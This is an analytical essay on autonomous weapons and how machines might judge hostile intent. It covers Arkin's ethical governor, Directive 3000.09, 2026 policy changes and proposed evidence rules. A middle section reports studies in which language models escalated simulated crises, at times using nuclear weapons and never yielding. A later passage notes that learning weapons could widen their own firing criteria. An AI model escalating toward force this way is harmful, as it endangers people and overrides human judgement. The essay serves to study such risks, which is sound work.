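Arkin named the central component the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapon that would carry it out. Arkin encoded the law of war and the ROE as two kinds of constraint: prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking a cemetery, and obligations, such as an order to engage a certain kind of enemy. The governor allows lethal force only if

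no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies

so the robot holds fire by default. If the governor allows force, a second step looks for the weapon and aim point that would achieve the purpose with the least harm to civilians.

In 2006 American forces watched about 190 Taliban fighters gather at a funeral in Afghanistan and held fire because the rules protected cemeteries. Arkin based one test on this event, and in his simulation the governor stopped a robot aircraft from attacking a similar gathering.

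A machine can check a location against a map, but it has no comparable reference for hostile intent. In a design like Arkin's, another part of the system has to mark "has shown hostile intent" as true or false before the governor's logic runs. If a boat has a 9% chance of being an attacker and the recognition software marks the condition as true, the governor will permit the shot because its logic is valid, even though the premise is probably false.

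Arkin knew recognition was hard and treated it as a separate research problem. He also intended the robots for specialised tasks in intense wars between states, with few civilians nearby. Most targets in such a war are lawful because of their status, so his proposal largely avoided the situations in which hostile intent matters most.

He also hoped that machines would avoid scenario fulfilment, and cited the Vincennes as an example. The ship's combat system did record the airliner's climb, but software can reproduce a human bias if its designers copy the human method, as the designers of the Navy's threat-rating algorithm did.

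### Can a machine afford to wait?

Arkin's most important argument was that a robot need not put its own survival first. A soldier who waits to see what a stranger is holding may die, but a commander can send a robot to find out and accept losing it.

The night raids in Afghanistan show why this is attractive. If a robot had come through the door alone, the woman who shone a light at it would not have endangered anyone.

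The firing threshold leads to the same conclusion. A destroyer's captain with 20 sailors at risk could justify firing on two men in a speedboat if the chance of attack was 2 / (2 + 20), or about 9%. If the destroyer were replaced with an uncrewed boat whose owners considered losing it as bad as a tenth of a death, the threshold would rise to 2 / (2 + 0.1), or about 95%.

The first of three good replies is that the machine may be guarding people. Patriot batteries and Phalanx guns exist to protect others, and a battery that lets a missile destroy its radar can't stop the next one.

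Owners may also value the machine far more than Arkin's argument assumes, because it is expensive, carries secrets or is hard to replace. But they don't always act as if they do. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. President Trump wrote that he had called off retaliatory strikes because killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate.

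Waiting may not reveal an approaching craft's purpose. If the speedboat has a closed hull and carries explosives, the robot may get no new information until the explosion. Waiting can still help, and would probably have saved the British Tornado.

Arkin's argument therefore works best for a cheap machine that is alone and is likely to get better evidence soon, and is weak for one that is the last defence of a crowded ship.

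### What American policy allows

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its current published text (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. An official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

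Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three again before the military fields it. The directive exempts two kinds of defensive system from this review:

- **Local defence.** The system protects a base with people in it, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle.
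- **Defence of uncrewed craft.** The system protects a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel on operations.

In both cases an operator must be able to stop an engagement, and the targets must be "materiel", meaning objects rather than people. But the second exemption, added in 2023, is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon protecting an uncrewed boat can therefore be exempt from senior review even if its operator would have ten minutes to decide.

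The directive nearly reverses Arkin's argument that a machine could wait because it had nobody aboard. It attaches fewer conditions to the weapon when nobody is aboard. The drafters may have reasoned that an uncrewed boat far from help needs some way to protect itself, but a mistaken shot from that boat kills just as many people as one from a destroyer. Exempt systems still have to pass tests and a legal review, and their operators must follow the ROE.

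The word "materiel" fits an incoming missile well, but it is less clear how it applies to a speedboat with two men in it. The directive relies on a separate military dictionary to define the word. It also does not define hostile intent, so a designer has to get the standard from the ROE, whose main definition does not state how sure anyone must be of that intent.

### The rules in 2026

The policy is changing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Defense Department memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text seems to have been published.

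Congress has been moving in a somewhat different direction. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved on 10 June. The bill emphasises human judgement and responsibility, but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The US military is organising to use more autonomy. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November he issued a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons will be defensive systems of the kind that the directive already exempts from senior review.

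International rules are further off. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week in November, and seven of them proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Decisions need consensus, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. On 21 November the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and have a group of experts report in 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

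The experts have at least agreed on a definition of autonomous weapon systems, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without human intervention. They think this is too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone on the ground. The definition would therefore cover a gun like Phalanx, and any treaty would have to decide how to treat local defence.

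The experts have also stopped using the phrase "meaningful human control" and now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). For a missile six seconds away, the appropriate judgement might be an officer's earlier decision to switch on automatic mode. The new phrase could also be used to excuse much weaker control over decisions that don't need to be made so quickly.

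### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could now be used to interpret rules written in ordinary words, such as "hostile intent". Given the SROE and a description of a boat, a model can produce a judgement on whether to fire. Researchers have tested how such models behave in crises, but mostly in the role of governments.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports an early test. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models and three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a world with no crisis.

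All five models escalated, and it was hard to predict when they would. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to about 26. This result is the most relevant to self-defence because nobody had attacked or threatened the countries at the start.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate teams of players. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and its instructions. When the models simulated a discussion, the players agreed with one another far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists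 or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. A panel of simulated advisers may therefore offer no more range of opinion than a single adviser.

In 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. His paper, *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that at least one side used a nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in those with a deadline. This should worry anyone who wants a model to judge whether an attack is imminent, because that means reasoning about how little time is left.

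A high rate in a game does not predict the rate in a real crisis. The models could have inferred that nobody would die, and the designers chose which actions were available. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers proliferation and arms control, but those are still decisions for governments, not watch officers.

None of the three studies scored whether a model could tell a threat from an imminent attack. Payne's game comes closest to testing this, because each side announced what it would do and then chose an action that could be different, and the models also had to forecast the opponent's next move. A model might escalate because it misjudges threats, or because it judges them correctly and chooses force anyway.

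A better test would use pairs of encounters that differ in one fact, such as whether the boat turns away, or whether the IFF is working or failed an hour ago. The model should change its answer when the fact matters and keep it when only the order of the reports has changed.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fires on fewer than one harmless contact in 10,000, the test would also need about 30,000 harmless contacts without a mistaken shot. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at that confidence level.

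### Respecting boundaries, except in defence

Some AI-safety researchers want a constraint that would apply to any powerful AI, not just to weapons. Andrew Critch proposed part of the basis for one in *«Boundaries»*, a series of essays he began in 2022. He divides a living system, such as a cell, a person or a country, into an interior and a surface. The surface has an incoming part, such as a person's senses, and an outgoing part, such as speech and movement.

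Normal dealings pass through the surface. A spoken request reaches someone's mind through the ears, and the person can refuse it, but a bullet affects the interior without using any channel the person controls. Critch measures such intrusions with information theory. Something has bypassed the surface if knowing the state of the outside world helps you predict a system's interior a moment later, even when you already know the current state of its interior and surface.

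David Dalrymple wants to verify an AI's plans against a formal model of the world before it acts, and he has suggested boundaries as a source of safety constraints. The appeal is that an AI might be able to respect people's boundaries without first working out everything they value.

An AI could be told to leave other people's boundaries alone except in defence, but it would then need a way to judge hostile intent. Critch's measure can identify an intrusion that has already happened, which is roughly a hostile act. The speedboat with a closed hull has not intruded on anything at 500 metres, and the destroyer's crew could die if the AI has to wait until it does. If the AI may act on an expected intrusion, somebody has to decide how likely and how close the intrusion must be, and the theory of boundaries doesn't supply either threshold.

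The measure can also miss signs that crews rely on. A fire-control radar beam does not count as an intrusion, because it reaches a ship through its sensors as an ordinary signal does, but the Sanremo handbook lists it as a sign of hostile intent.

Two agents with the same exception could also provoke each other into attacking, like Schelling's armed householder and burglar. It is also not always clear who is defending. The Vincennes was in Iranian waters when it shot down the airliner, and an AI that had already crossed someone's boundary might claim self-defence against that person's response.

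The proposal could still rule out a great deal of unprovoked harm, and it gives a clearer account of harm than the word "hostile" does. But the exception needs its own theory of evidence, timing and initial aggression.

### Rules about evidence

Designers can still limit the permission without such a theory. Each of the eight candidate rules below would have changed at least one recorded case or the response to it, but each could also cause a system to miss a real threat.

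A system should fire only on conduct that its sensors can record, never on someone's description of it. Before the 2010 air strike in Uruzgan, personnel described the way civilian vehicles were driving as "flanking". Under this rule, a system would have had to use the vehicles' recorded route instead. But sensors can also record digging, which may be harmless, so designers would also need to know how often harmless people do it.

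The rule would miss an attacker who behaves normally until the end. An enemy might also imitate the listed conduct to provoke a false alarm. Ruben Gallego, a US senator, warned Hegseth about this kind of manipulation in a letter on the revision of Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026) argued that the United States could lose its bases in a country after a shooting of civilians or allied troops, and that adversaries therefore have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing such a shooting.

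Next, the system should require at least two independent sources. On the Vincennes, several reports of a descent may all have come from one man on a voice circuit. Software can tag each report with the sensor it came from and count repeated reports only once, which is difficult for people in a noisy room. It would also have compared the reports with the radar record, which showed a climb. But waiting for a second source causes delay. The Gravely's crew had about six seconds left when they shot down a missile, and a system that waited for a second sensor could have lost the ship. Designers could relax the rule for targets that almost no harmless object resembles.

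The system should also check that its identification channels work by regularly querying an aircraft it knows to be friendly. This might have saved the jet that the Gettysburg shot down. Even a suspected fault makes silence weaker evidence of a missile. In the Gettysburg example, a missile was 100 times as likely as a friendly jet to be silent if the IFF was working. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the IFF has failed unnoticed, a friendly jet will be silent about 11% of the time, and the ratio drops to about nine.

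If a system held fire whenever this check failed, an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming the IFF, and then attack. It would be better for the system to disregard a missing IFF reply when the check fails and decide based on the other evidence.

### Rules about time and risk

A fixed time limit would prevent "imminent" from being interpreted too broadly. Colonel Klein treated two fuel tankers stuck in mud as an imminent threat to his base at Kunduz, and a limit of a few minutes would have ruled that out. The same limit would stop a machine from attacking a bomb-maker in a remote village whose device could not reach any troops for days, even if nobody ever found him again. That seems acceptable, since commanders could still decide to attack him under their offensive authority.

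The time limit should count down to the moment when the attacker could release its weapon, or to the defender's last effective shot if that comes sooner. At 380 knots, an aircraft one minute from a ship is just over six nautical miles away. If the Vincennes had faced a real F-14, and a rule had made it wait until the jet was that close, the jet could have fired a missile from 13 miles before the ship was allowed to respond.

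A rule requiring a warning when there is time would have given the man with the yellow can in Helmand a chance to stop before the Marines shot him. It would also have helped the Stark, because a machine would have radioed the Iraqi jet at 43 miles without waiting for Moncrief's approval. But the rule could let through a truck bomber like the one in Beirut, who needs only the few seconds that a warning takes. The system should not count silence as evidence of hostility unless it has some sign that the warning got through, since the pilot of the airliner that the Vincennes shot down may never have heard its warnings.

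An uncrewed boat can also withdraw, which gives a harmless stranger room and tests whether a hostile one will follow. It can't withdraw if it is escorting a tanker that can't keep up.

A rule that the machine should accept risk to itself would have changed the Tornado case, because a Patriot system with nobody near its radar could have waited to see whether the supposed missile was real. But a real missile could have destroyed the radar and left the people it protected exposed to the next ballistic missile. The rule therefore has to depend on what the machine is protecting at the time. Attackers would also learn that they could get close to machines that follow this rule, so owners who adopt it should expect to lose some machines.

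### Rules about changes and records

A system should not be able to widen its own criteria. Early in the Iraq war, American troops came to treat a shovel as a sign of hostile intent. Fewer farmers might have died if someone had been required to ask how many harmless people showed each new sign before approving it.

When a machine that learns from its own shots destroys a harmless boat, no attack follows, just as none follows when it destroys a real attacker in time. Unless someone inspects the wreck, the machine may count both as successes and become more willing to fire. Lundgren and Wood add that weapons that learn in the field almost certainly can't go through the testing that armed forces need before using them.

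Banning this would leave the system slow to recognise a new kind of drone, and someone could die while people review the change. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this delay by requiring tests of how quickly people can reprogram the software. It also requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms or targets change substantially, but only for weapons that already needed one.

People can widen the criteria too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how troops use them. An order could widen such a weapon's permission overnight without changing its code.

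The last rule is to keep a record that outsiders can audit. Such a record could have shown whether the boats that helicopters sank on 4 May 2026 were attackers or traders, though it would not have stopped the helicopters. The directive requires data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, but those personnel need not include anyone outside the military. A useful record would cover every contact the system tracked, including those it nearly fired on, so that auditors could calculate a false-alarm rate. It should also contain the firing threshold and the name of the person who set it.

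Such a record could lead the system to miss attacks in two ways. An enemy who captured it would learn how close a boat can come before the system fires. Keeping the full record ashore would reduce that risk. Officers who expect blame for every false alarm may also set the threshold too high. Auditors could make this less likely by examining missed attacks as closely as wrongful shots.
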